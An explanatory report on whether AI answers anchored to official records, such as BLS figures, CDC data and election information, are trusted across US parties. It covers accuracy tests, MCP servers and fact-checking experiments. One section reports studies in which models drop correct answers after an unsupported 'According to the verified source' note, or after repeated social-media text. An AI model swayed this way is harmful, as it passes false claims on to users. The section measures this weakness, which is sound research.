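# Can citing official records make AI answers trusted by both Republicans and Democrats?

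## What does it mean to anchor an AI answer to an official record?

Anchoring means designing an AI system to take its factual claims from official records and show which record it used. An official record is information a public body issues in its official role, such as a certified election result, an unemployment rate or a vaccine schedule. Some AI developers, civic groups and government agencies want chatbots to work this way, partly because they hope voters from opposing parties would accept the same answer. Most of the research on this question comes from the United States, and its findings may not hold where agencies or parties have a different standing.

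Suppose someone asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether unemployment in the United States rose last year. The chatbot may answer from its training, which covers only text gathered up to a cutoff date. Without a search tool, it has no later information. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, without internet access. The model reproduced past unemployment rates fairly accurately back to the Second World War. When asked about quarters after its cutoff and told always to give an answer, it supplied forecasts. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found a similar break in GPT-4o, which could recall unemployment rates to a tenth of a point before its cutoff but showed no recall after it. Newer models have later cutoffs but still lack data for some recent months, and a user may not be able to tell a remembered figure from a guess.

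A system with web search can answer from news reports instead. On January 9, 2026, Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sluggish economy crawls on with 50,000 jobs added in December* that unemployment had ticked down to 4.4%. The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Economy added 50,000 jobs in December* (2026) also said the rate "fell to 4.4%". In *December jobs report shows a decidedly weaker labor market*, Elise Gould (2026) of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, said unemployment had risen, because she compared the same 4.4% with 4.0% at the start of 2025. All three accounts were correct, since they used different starting months. A chatbot that copied the first headline it found would tell its user that unemployment fell.

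The anchored answer cites the agency that produces the figure. It might read: "Yes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate at 4.1% in December 2024 and 4.4% in December 2025," with a link to the release. Both numbers appear in one table of that release, *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), which all the news reports were describing. The bureau wrote that the rate "changed little" from November to December.

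Even here, the system must choose which period to use. On December 4, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a November unemployment rate of 4.0%, so the system should tell a user who meant "over the past twelve months" that unemployment fell. The bureau's revised figures support every row below.

| Comparison | Rate at start | Rate at end | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to December 2025 | 4.5% | 4.4% | Down |
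| January 2025 to December 2025 | 4.0% | 4.4% | Up |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 4.1% | 4.4% | Up |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 4.5% | 4.0% | Down |

Anchoring determines where the number comes from, but not which comparison answers the question. A reader who suspects the chatbot of political bias could accept every figure in the table and still object to the choice of row.

### Anchoring without deference

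Anchoring is a rule about where a claim comes from and whether the reader can see that source. Deference means accepting a claim as true because of who made it, without weighing the claim separately. People confuse the two because both can produce sentences that name an agency. A system that repeats an agency's position as plain fact, with no source, defers without anchoring. A system can also anchor without deferring, since an anchored answer can say that people dispute the record.

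The count of new jobs in 2025 is a good example. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the year's gain at 584,000. The month before, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had said the government could be overstating job gains by about 60,000 a month because of how it accounts for companies that open and close. Rugaber reported that remark, along with a preliminary estimate that the bureau's yearly check against unemployment insurance filings could remove 911,000 jobs from the total for March 2025. An overstatement of 60,000 a month over the whole year would total 720,000 jobs and turn the gain into a loss. An anchored answer written that January could start with the official figure of 584,000, link to it, and then add Powell's doubt and the coming revision so that the reader would know how reliable the figure was.

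Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its published description of how Claude should behave that Claude's confidence in a claim should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". In the same document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political ...". These aims can conflict. A chatbot that departs from an agency's position because of the evidence may seem partisan to people who trust the agency, while one that keeps to that position may seem partisan to people who distrust it.

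Readers can also defer to the chatbot or to the agency that published the record. Anthropic accepts that people will rely on AI systems much as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia, and wants their trust to depend on whether the source is reliable. A link to the release lets anyone confirm that the bureau published 4.4%. But nobody outside the bureau can repeat the household interviews, so even with a good citation, readers have to rely partly on the bureau.

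### Three kinds of official record

How much a reader must still rely on the record keeper depends on the kind of record. An event record is an official record that something happened, such as a roll-call vote, a court ruling or a certified election result. The clerk who compiles a roll call has little to decide, since each member either voted a certain way or did not. Certifying an election takes more judgment, because officials must first rule on challenged ballots. A court ruling also involves a lot of judgment, but the court exercises it, and the record establishes only how the judges ruled, not whether they were right.

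An official statistic is a figure that a public agency estimates by a published method. The unemployment rate, for example, is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone working or unemployed. For December 2025 that was 7.5 million out of 171.5 million, or 4.4%. The rate depends on who counts as unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks or could not start one. That December, 6.2 million people outside the labour force wanted a job. Adding them to both the unemployed and the labour force would give a rate of about 7.7%, up from a little over 7% a year earlier. So a critic who says that the official rate understates joblessness has a reasonable argument about the definition, though joblessness also rose on this wider definition.

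An official figure also depends on the bureau's methods. The bureau surveys a sample of households, adjusts the results for seasonal patterns such as holiday hiring, and recalculates the adjustment at the end of each year. That recalculation changed the November 2025 figure from 4.6% to 4.5% and three other months of the year by a tenth of a point. October 2025 has no figure because a government shutdown stopped the survey, and the bureau warns that its 2025 annual averages, which cover eleven months, are not strictly comparable with those of other years. None of this suggests partisan tampering, but two chatbots that give different figures for November could both be citing the bureau, one using the original 4.6% and the other the revised 4.5%.

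Official guidance is an agency's judgment or recommendation, and goes beyond recording or counting. A childhood vaccine schedule draws on trial results and counts of disease, but to decide which children should receive a dose, and at what age, officials must also weigh benefits against risks, costs and the chance that parents will not follow a complicated timetable. Two health agencies could agree on every number and still recommend different schedules. An AI answer that relies on guidance is safest when it attributes the recommendation ("the agency recommends a first dose at this age"), since the official record shows what the agency recommended. The citation alone does not establish whether a parent should follow the advice.

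A fact-checker's verdict differs from an official record. Fact-checkers are professional organisations, usually private and with no official role, that publish verdicts on whether public claims are true. Suppose a senator says that unemployment "soared" last year. A fact-checker has to decide that the remark deserves a check, pick a comparison, and judge whether a rise from 4.1% to 4.4% counts as soaring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes none of these judgments. It publishes the unemployment rate on a fixed schedule, whatever politicians say. The fact-checker may well cite the bureau's figures, so people who resent the verdict might still accept the figures. But a chatbot that answers a question about the senator's remark is doing a fact-checker's job, even if every number in its answer links to an official table.

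### Trust, belief, use and accuracy

Claims that anchoring "works" can refer to several outcomes, which researchers measure in different ways. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a source when surveyed. Belief change is how much a person's acceptance of a claim shifts after reading an answer or correction. Researchers usually measure it with an experiment in which only some participants see the answer. Uptake is the choice to use an AI system, or to use it again. Accuracy is whether the answer is right, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

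People's stated trust in a source can differ from whether they believe its claims or keep using it. More than half of American households use AI tools, according to Census Bureau data cited in USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026), while only 14% of users trust the information they get from them, so inferring use from stated trust would give far too low an estimate. Someone might also tell a pollster that they distrust federal agencies, yet accept the unemployment rate when they see it because they have no other figure and no particular reason to doubt this one. People's answers to general questions about institutions reflect their feelings about the current government, whereas an experiment on a single claim tests how they respond to one number. Even a reader who accepts an unwelcome correction might take the next question to a chatbot with more agreeable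 answers.

Measuring accuracy is complicated because researchers often use the official record as the standard. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had AI agents with web search estimate American economic indicators every hour before each official release, and scored them against the released values. When the researchers let the agents run for five more days, the estimates jumped to the published figure. This is good evidence that such systems can find an official number once it exists. But someone who thinks the number is wrong would take a perfect score only as confirmation that the system repeats the government's figures.

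### The case for anchoring, and the main doubt

The fullest public case for anchoring comes from USAFacts, an American organisation that republishes government data and describes itself as nonpartisan. It wants political opponents to argue "from the same set of facts", and points to a poll it ran with AP-NORC in which 43% of respondents blamed the country's divisions on people relying on different facts. USAFacts' *Reliable data is an essential public good* explains why those shared facts should come from government data. Career statisticians collect most of the data and work independently of any administration, and the published figures do not always make the sitting president look good. The statisticians follow published methods and disclose revisions and limits in public footnotes. The government also needs reliable figures itself, because the Federal Reserve uses them to set interest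 rates and agencies use them to distribute money.

USAFacts describes a trained model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training, and an ordinary web search can return outdated pages or figures without their context. USAFacts' *AI-ready data* therefore proposes retrieval, which means fetching documents or data when a user asks a question, so that the answer doesn't rely only on training. Systems should fetch economic indicators live from the agency and be tested regularly for accuracy. FedScoop reported that the Census Bureau has released software that links AI models to its data, and USAFacts, which has a stake in the argument, offers its own link. Officials under presidents of both parties have backed the idea. USAFacts advised the Commerce Department on data for generative AI in 2024, under the Biden administration, and in March 2026 the Trump White House asked Congress to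 fund putting federal datasets into formats that AI systems can use. This agreement among officials is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether voters in either party would trust the answers.

The main doubt is that readers who distrust an agency may have little reason to trust an AI answer anchored to its records. The poll that USAFacts cites to show demand for common facts also found that the share of Americans who trust information from federal agencies fell from 18% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. USAFacts concedes that there is "no perfect way to know" whether someone is manipulating data, though it argues that manipulation would not go unnoticed. It also grants that administrations often steer data collection towards their own priorities. Even an accurate statistic can therefore reflect a political choice about what to count. USAFacts opposed the government's decisions in 2025 to end a yearly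 survey of food security and a count of billion-dollar disasters.

Supporters can reply that trusting a checkable figure takes less faith than trusting an institution, and that someone who dislikes the government may still accept its numbers. That is plausible, but a poll on stated trust can't test it, because it is a claim about belief change. The 11% is also an average over everyone, so it could hide a partisan gap, which is the difference in percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on the same survey question. If Republicans and Democrats distrust agencies equally, citing an agency will persuade few people but will not favour a side. A partisan gap would be a harder problem, because the same citation could then reassure one party's voters and put off the other's.

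## Do official records make AI answers more accurate?

Voters in either party have little reason to trust an answer that cites an official record but gets the figure wrong. Most accuracy tests come from the United States, and they suggest chatbots usually report an official figure correctly once they have it. Finding the figure is harder, and many chatbots answer even when they can't find it.

### From the question to the official figure

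In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues explain the process with a question about dentists. They ran a pilot for the US Digital Corps, a federal fellowship for early-career technologists. The question concerns CDC PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

1. A user asks what percentage of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018.
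2. The model checks which tools it has. A tool is a small program with a written description, and one description here reads "fetches data from the CDC PLACES dataset".
3. The model works out what the tool needs: the year, the code for dental visits, and the county as the level of geography.
4. The tool turns these into a query and sends it to the agency's application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data directly from a database.
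5. The database returns a figure, and the model puts it into a sentence.

If the model picks the wrong year or measure in the third step, the database will return an official figure that answers a different question, and a link to the agency would not reveal the mistake.

The tools in this example follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it to an offshoot of the non-profit Linux Foundation in December 2025. FedScoop reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have also adopted it. An agency writes one program, an MCP server, which offers the tools and passes queries to the database. Any chatbot that supports the standard can use that server. Luke Keller, the Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, compared MCP to a switchboard operator, but cautioned that it is "one of many answers".

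The Census Bureau links AI models to its data through software called an MCP server, which so far covers only part of that data. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) has opened a preview of an MCP server for GovInfo, its archive of statutes, congressional documents and federal notices, so chatbots can fetch records of events as well as statistics. Google's Data Commons, which combines public statistics from many agencies, also has one, and USAFacts is testing one that covers several federal agencies.

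GPO promises in *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* that its server will give the same response to any model that makes the same request. That could reassure people who suspect one company's chatbot of bias, since they could ask a rival company's chatbot. But each chatbot would still generate its own request and summary.

Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial servers for Census data and another for federal spending data. They worried that the people who built them might introduce errors or leave out context. A user who sees "Census" in an answer may not know who wrote the program that retrieved the data.

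### The Digital Corps pilot

The fellows tested two datasets in July and August 2025. PLACES is fairly simple, with flat tables on a platform that many agencies use. USAspending, the Treasury's database of federal contracts, grants and loans, is much more complicated.

In the first round, the fellows asked the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4.1) and Gemini (2.5 Flash) 18 questions about PLACES and 22 about USAspending, ten times each. When a question called for a specific figure, the two chatbots were right 2.1% of the time on PLACES and never on USAspending. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave a wrong figure in 73% of trials, while Gemini declined to answer in 63%. Both scored 88% or more on questions about how the agencies produce the data, probably because agencies publish those explanations as ordinary text.

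Many of the wrong figures came from the wrong year's release. The CDC publishes PLACES data two years after collecting it, so the figures for 2022 are in the 2024 release, but the chatbots tended to look in the 2022 release. Mendoza and colleagues warn of a "veneer of authority," in which a user could check the link, see that it leads to the CDC, and accept a number that the CDC never published for that year.

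The second round tested ChatGPT's ability to find a figure separately from its ability to understand one. The fellows gave it six questions on each dataset, worded in seven ways. Prompts that named the dataset or asked for citations raised its accuracy to only 4.2%. When they asked it to write its own database query, it produced a valid one 17% of the time. But when they pasted the database's response into the chat, it answered almost every question correctly. Its main difficulty was retrieving the data, so developers will gain little by telling a chatbot to cite official sources if it can't access them.

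For the third round, the fellows built an MCP server for each dataset and connected both to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Condition | CDC PLACES | USAspending |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini, no server | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with server | 100% | 89.5% |

The widely quoted figure of 95% is the average of the two scores in the bottom row. Of the two USAspending answers that fell short, one was wrong only because part of the government's API was down, and the other was partly correct. But the rows aren't directly comparable, because the fellows changed the model between rounds, wrote new PLACES questions, and excluded three USAspending questions from the 89.5% score because their server had no tool for them. They also report a rise from 18% to 95%, which seems to compare Claude without the servers to Claude with them. This comparison is fairer and still shows a very large gain.

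On the three questions left out, Claude usually said it couldn't find the answer when it didn't have the server. With the server, it sometimes used an unsuitable tool and gave a wrong figure. Across both datasets, it declined to answer in only 3.4% of trials. A server that covers only part of an agency's data could therefore make some answers worse, unless its builders also teach the model when to decline.

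A perfect score also depends on what the fellows counted as correct. PLACES figures are estimates that the CDC produces by combining a health survey with census data in a statistical model. One question asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County had more diabetes. According to the fellows' answer key, Cameron's rate was slightly higher, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be meaningful. A chatbot that retrieved both numbers correctly and named Cameron could therefore still mislead its user.

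### Newer tests

The near-zero scores from mid-2025 are weak evidence about today's chatbots, many of which can run code and operate a web browser. In 2025 the fellows also tried an AI agent that could browse. It loaded the USAspending pages but set the wrong filters, and returned a wrong answer after more than 16 minutes. The server produced the right answer in about a minute.

Other researchers have also found that models explain data better than they fetch it. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, asked models about public education and workforce data. The models defined terms well, but did much worse when asked for a particular school's enrolment or the earnings of a programme's graduates. They did worse still when the task required writing code. Dotter and Shao (2026) of the research firm Mathematica found in *Trusting your LLM* that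 models were substantially more accurate on complex statistical data when they could run code on it, and made large errors when they relied on reasoning alone. Clear descriptions of the data also helped, and agencies can provide those without building a server.

Official guidance is harder to handle than a single number. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food benefit, whose rules change often. The company wrote 459 scenarios, had policy experts check the marking scheme, and tested models with and without web search. In results last updated in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, answered correctly 71.7% of the time. Vals AI found that how a model used its tools mattered more than its built-in knowledge. The company no longer runs the test on new models, so the results can't show how much newer models have improved.

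There is less evidence from other countries. In Britain, the Open Data Institute checked chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about public services against the government's website. It too raised concerns about whether people could rely on the answers.

USAFacts has released USABench, an open-source test of how accurately AI models answer questions about government data. A shared test like this could settle whether a particular server helps, because the strongest result so far comes from people who tested their own servers. USAFacts also offers a server, so USABench scores from outside groups would be more convincing.

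### Voting questions

Voting rules are a good test of anchoring AI answers to official records because an official answer nearly always exists. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on an audit of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November midterms. The Dewey Square Group ran the audit for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or skip a required step.

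Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit said it got similar results on the web version. Such large differences suggest that developers can avoid many of these errors using information that is already public.

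This information is scattered, which is part of the difficulty. According to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026), American elections involve about 10,000 local jurisdictions, and a voter or chatbot has to find the right website among them. Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles election information, announced a partnership with OpenAI to supply ChatGPT with this information before the midterms. This could well make answers more accurate, but it also puts a private organisation between the voter and the election office.

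States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) shows that AI answers can be accurate even when they don't mention the state's official election site. The organisation tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in either, yet ChatGPT mentioned the official site, where users could confirm the information, in only 39.4% of its answers.

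How often ChatGPT mentioned the official site depended heavily on the type of question. It did so in 88.2% of answers about polling places, probably because it couldn't look up the user's precinct itself. When asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time and drew heavily on Wikipedia. States United did not count those omissions as errors. A study reported in September in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) did count incomplete answers, along with outdated ones, and found that together they made up nearly a third of answers. The gap between zero and a third therefore comes partly from what each group counted as a failure and partly from the states, dates and chatbots they tested.

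### When sources conflict

A web search usually returns several documents, and they may disagree. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handle such conflicts. They invented people, buildings and events so that no model could already know the facts. For each one they wrote two tables that differed in a single detail, such as a date of birth, and asked the model which version was right. They did this first without naming any sources. Then they attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Their measure of source preference is a difference in probability:

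preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

A positive value means that naming the sources made the model more likely to pick answer A. Averaged over 7,440 pairs of tables, the models' preferences were consistent. Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. So these models already lean towards official sources without being specially designed to.

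Repetition easily overturns that lean. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version. When they credited a single table to two users, the models stayed with the government. So the repeated text swayed the models, and the number of people behind the claim hardly mattered. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and giving it a similar instruction reduced the effect by up to 79.2%. A false claim copied by dozens of websites might therefore outweigh one official page, though the experiment used invented facts in a multiple-choice format, and real searches are messier.

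Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, studied the opposite danger, in which a model trusts a source too much. They asked eight models trivia questions, then asked again with the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. They counted how many correct answers changed to X.

| Model | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
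| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

The note contained no evidence and didn't identify the source. More authoritative wording generally flipped more answers. When the user instead claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer, the effect was weaker in most models. Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by 79.6 points with the "verified source" but by only 0.8 points with the self-described expert. Developers have worked hard to stop models from agreeing with whatever users say, but these results suggest that this work doesn't stop models from accepting false claims attributed to a source.

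Gemini's result shows that a model can resist a false label. But a model that ignored every source, and so was useless for anchoring, would also score well on this test. A fix that Kumar and Chopra tried raises the same doubt. They removed a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies an endorsement from a source, and Qwen3.5's agreement with the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They did not check whether the model would still accept a correction from a correct source.

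### How far deference helps

A little arithmetic shows when deference pays. Suppose a model working alone is right with probability *m*, and its source is right with probability *s*. The model adopts the source's answer in a share *d* of cases, regardless of whether the source is right. Then:

accuracy = (1 − *d*) × *m* + *d* × *s* = *m* + *d* × (*s* − *m*)

Deferring to a source raises a model's accuracy when the source is more reliable than the model, and lowers it when the source is less reliable. A model without search can only guess last month's unemployment rate, so *m* is low. If accuracy means matching the published figure, *s* is close to 1, and the model should defer almost completely. In Kumar and Chopra's trivia test, the source was always wrong, so *s* was 0. GPT-5.4 was right about 92% of the time on its own and deferred in about 45% of cases. The formula gives an accuracy of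 51%, close to the measured result.

A well-designed system would vary *d* with the quality of the source. The words "verified source" are a poor guide to quality, since anyone can put them on a web page. An agency's own MCP server is a much better guide, because the figure comes straight from the agency's database. But a direct connection can't correct a mistake in the database or an agency judgment that the evidence doesn't support. When the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, a chatbot that copied the page would have changed its answer too. A test that graded the chatbot against the official text would have marked both answers correct.

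## Does distrust of fact-checkers stop corrections from working?

Distrust of fact-checkers weakens corrections but rarely cancels their effect, according to experiments conducted mostly in the United States. Because Republicans have distrusted fact-checkers for years and researchers have tested corrections on both parties, this evidence can suggest how partisans might respond to unwelcome corrections from AI. A bigger problem outside the experiments is that people may never see the correction.

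### How wide is the gap?

The best-known figures come from a 2019 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor…*. In it, 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Independents were almost evenly divided, according to Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019). Poynter (2019) reported that half of adults thought fact-checkers were unbiased, compared with 26% who thought so of news organisations.

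These figures are more than seven years old, and no pollster seems to have repeated the question in 2025 or 2026. The nearest newer measures show smaller gaps. In January 2025, Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* reported that 73% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for social media companies to rely on independent fact-checkers for posts about public health. David Rand and Cameron Martel, then both at MIT, ran a poll the same month and wrote in The Hill's *We need content moderation* that 63% of Republicans supported "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. But these polls asked whether fact-checkers should have a role, and someone could think fact-checkers are biased and still prefer them to nothing.

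Attitudes to the news media are another rough guide to views of fact-checkers. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 45% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats think media reporting is rarely or never based on facts. Republicans have recently warmed to the media a little. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reported a sharp rise in their trust, and *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) found increases in both parties. Republicans' views of fact-checkers may have softened too, but questions about the news can't establish that.

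### Why Republicans distrust fact-checkers more

Many conservatives say that fact-checkers pick on Republicans. In *PARTISAN TILT*, the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters counted five months of 2025 rulings by PolitiFact, one of the largest American fact-checkers, and 52 of the 62 rulings on Republicans were "Mostly False" or worse. In *When 'Fact-Checkers' Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, Graham (2025) objected that PolitiFact had checked Donald Trump 1,124 times. PolitiFact explained that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make claims that get attention.

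Neither count can separate bias from a real difference in honesty. Fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so the share they rate false doesn't measure how often a party's politicians are wrong. A fairer test would draw claims at random from both parties and have judges rate them without knowing who made them.

Complaints about particular verdicts can be more persuasive. The Washington Examiner's *The 'fact-checker' era cannot end soon enough* cites a Fox News host's claim that Joe Biden's "wide-open southern border" was to blame for fentanyl deaths. PolitiFact rated the claim false, while reporting 4.5 million encounters with migrants at that border. Careful people could accept that number and still disagree about whether the border was "wide open" or what caused the deaths. Steve Hayes, editor of the centre-right Dispatch, said in a news story carried by MarketBeat that fact-checkers'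 mistakes had justified some suspicion, and that some Republicans simply disliked being caught in a falsehood.

Slanted verdicts are unlikely to be the only reason Republicans trust fact-checkers less than Democrats do. Martel and Rand (2024) found this gap in a survey of 1,000 people, reported in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. According to MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), the gap appeared whether the fact-checking organisation leaned left or right.

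A second explanation is that Republicans encounter and spread more false claims, so even a fair fact-checker would rule against their side more often. Several American studies have found that conservatives share more misinformation, and LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) notes that conservative and pro-Trump users on X are more likely to share low-quality sources. A sceptic can reply that somebody had to decide which sources were low quality, and that this judgment could be biased. What ordinary users share is also poor evidence of how honest politicians are.

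Party leaders may also have taught their voters to distrust fact-checkers. Republican politicians were attacking fact-checkers by 2012, and Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, said Trump "sped up a trend that had already begun". Such attacks can work. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *New study shows local news is vulnerable to partisan attacks*, people who read a Republican politician's attack on a local newspaper rated the paper's reputation much lower, especially if they were Republicans. Attacks on fact-checkers probably have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test them.

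Martel and Rand found that Republicans who knew more about the news, reasoned more analytically and had better web skills distrusted fact-checkers more than other Republicans did. This could be because they hear more of what their leaders say or because they have noticed real bias, and the finding doesn't show which.

### The warning-label experiments

After their survey, Martel and Rand ran 21 online experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) describes the design. Each participant saw between 12 and 36 headlines, some true and some false, with some favourable to each party. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either fact-checkers' warning labels on most of the false headlines or no labels. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven,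 they rated how likely they would be to share them.

| Participants | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrusted fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These percentages are relative reductions. If people believed 30 out of 100 false headlines without labels, a 27.6% reduction would lower that to about 22, and a 12.9% reduction would lower it to about 26. Among people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the labels were about half as effective as usual at reducing belief and about a third less effective than usual at reducing sharing. Rand said that he and Martel saw no evidence of a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief.

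### Why people accept corrections from sources they distrust

As with government agencies, people can distrust fact-checkers in general and still accept that a particular story is made up. Martel and Rand suggest that some people trust fact-checkers' skill but dislike how they choose what to check. A label may also prompt readers to look again at a headline and find their own reasons to doubt it. Some Republicans may tell pollsters they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show which side they are on.

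Reputation could matter too, since people risk embarrassment if they share something already marked false. That might explain why, among distrustful participants, the labels kept more of their effect on sharing than on belief. Martel and Rand offer all these explanations only as possibilities.

Other research finds that people judge individual fact-checks less harshly than they judge fact-checkers as a profession. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in specific fact-checks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale. Trump supporters averaged 0.56 and Biden supporters 0.64, a real but modest difference.

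*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, reports two experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign that are especially relevant to anchoring, because the corrections quoted official statistics. The first used Trump's convention speech, which described rising crime. Some participants read a news article about the speech, and others read the same article with a fact-check citing FBI data on the long-term fall in violent crime. Some of those who saw the fact-check also read a statement by Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, questioning the FBI's figures. Others read both that statement and his suggestion that the FBI was politically compromised because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton.

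The fact-check made beliefs about crime more accurate among supporters of both candidates, even when Manafort's attack followed it. In the second experiment, held on the night of a presidential debate, a correction citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics made beliefs about unemployment in Michigan and Ohio more accurate, including among Trump supporters.

Neither correction changed how people felt about Trump. His supporters could accept the figure without thinking less of him, which may be one reason they accepted it. Trust in federal agencies has shifted a great deal since 2016, so people may respond differently to a chatbot that cites the same agencies today.

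### Do corrections work less well on Republicans?

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, which tests AI-written fact-checks, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) write that most earlier studies find political ideology makes little or no difference to whether corrections work. They also list exceptions. Lees, McCarter and Sarno (2022) found that Twitter's "disputed" tags reduced willingness to share false news only among Democrats and independents. Jennings and Stroud (2023) found that Facebook's labels worked less well on Republicans. Yaqub and colleagues (2020) found that fact-checkers' labels discouraged Democrats more than Republicans from sharing false news.

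Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in a study that Nyhan and colleagues discuss. No correction backfired, but people's responses varied with their ideology on about 80% of the issues. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans true and false political posts. Fact-checks helped them tell the two apart, but labels from independent fact-checkers reduced engagement with misleading posts less than labels from AI or other users did.

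These results are compatible, because a correction can work on both parties and still work better on one. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats believe a false claim. If Republicans respond like Martel and Rand's most distrustful participants, and Democrats respond like their participants overall, belief falls to about 52% among Republicans and 22% among Democrats. Both parties are better informed but remain about 30 points apart. Many Republicans do trust fact-checkers, so the real difference in response would probably be smaller. Even so, evidence that corrections work across parties doesn't show that they bring the parties closer together.

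### From surveys to everyday life

Martel and Rand's participants were taking a survey that asked them to evaluate headlines, and those who saw labels saw them on most of the false ones. Someone scrolling through a feed pays less attention and sees fewer labels. A simple calculation shows how much coverage matters:

overall fall in belief = share of false posts with a label × fall in belief when there is a label

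If labels reach one false post in ten, a 27.6% fall in belief in labeled posts becomes a fall of less than 3% across all false posts. This assumes that each post is equally believable and that labels don't affect belief in the other posts. But people sometimes take a missing label as a sign that a post is true, which would shrink the benefit further.

Participants in these experiments also could not choose whether to see the labels. When Martel and Rand let people choose in a separate task, those who trusted fact-checkers more were more likely to want to see the labels. The people a correction could help most may therefore be the least likely to look for one. People similarly choose whether to ask a chatbot a question.

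*Inattention and Differential Exposure*, by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, tested an Associated Press fact-check of Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In January 2021, the researchers showed it to half of a nationally representative American sample. The fact-check lowered belief in false statements by 0.20 points on a four-point scale, a modest effect. It also made people better at telling true statements from false ones, regardless of their party, their opinion of Trump or their trust in authoritative sources.

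Yet belief in widespread fraud remained common among Trump voters two years later. The researchers examined web browsing around the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that about half of Americans saw no articles about election fraud, not counting social media posts. Very few saw a fact-check. Most Trump supporters who read about fraud saw more articles that questioned the claims than articles that didn't. But they were more likely than Biden supporters to read the unquestioning articles, including after reading sceptical ones, which can undo the effect of a correction. The false belief seems to have lasted more because people paid little attention to coverage of the claims than because they resisted corrections.

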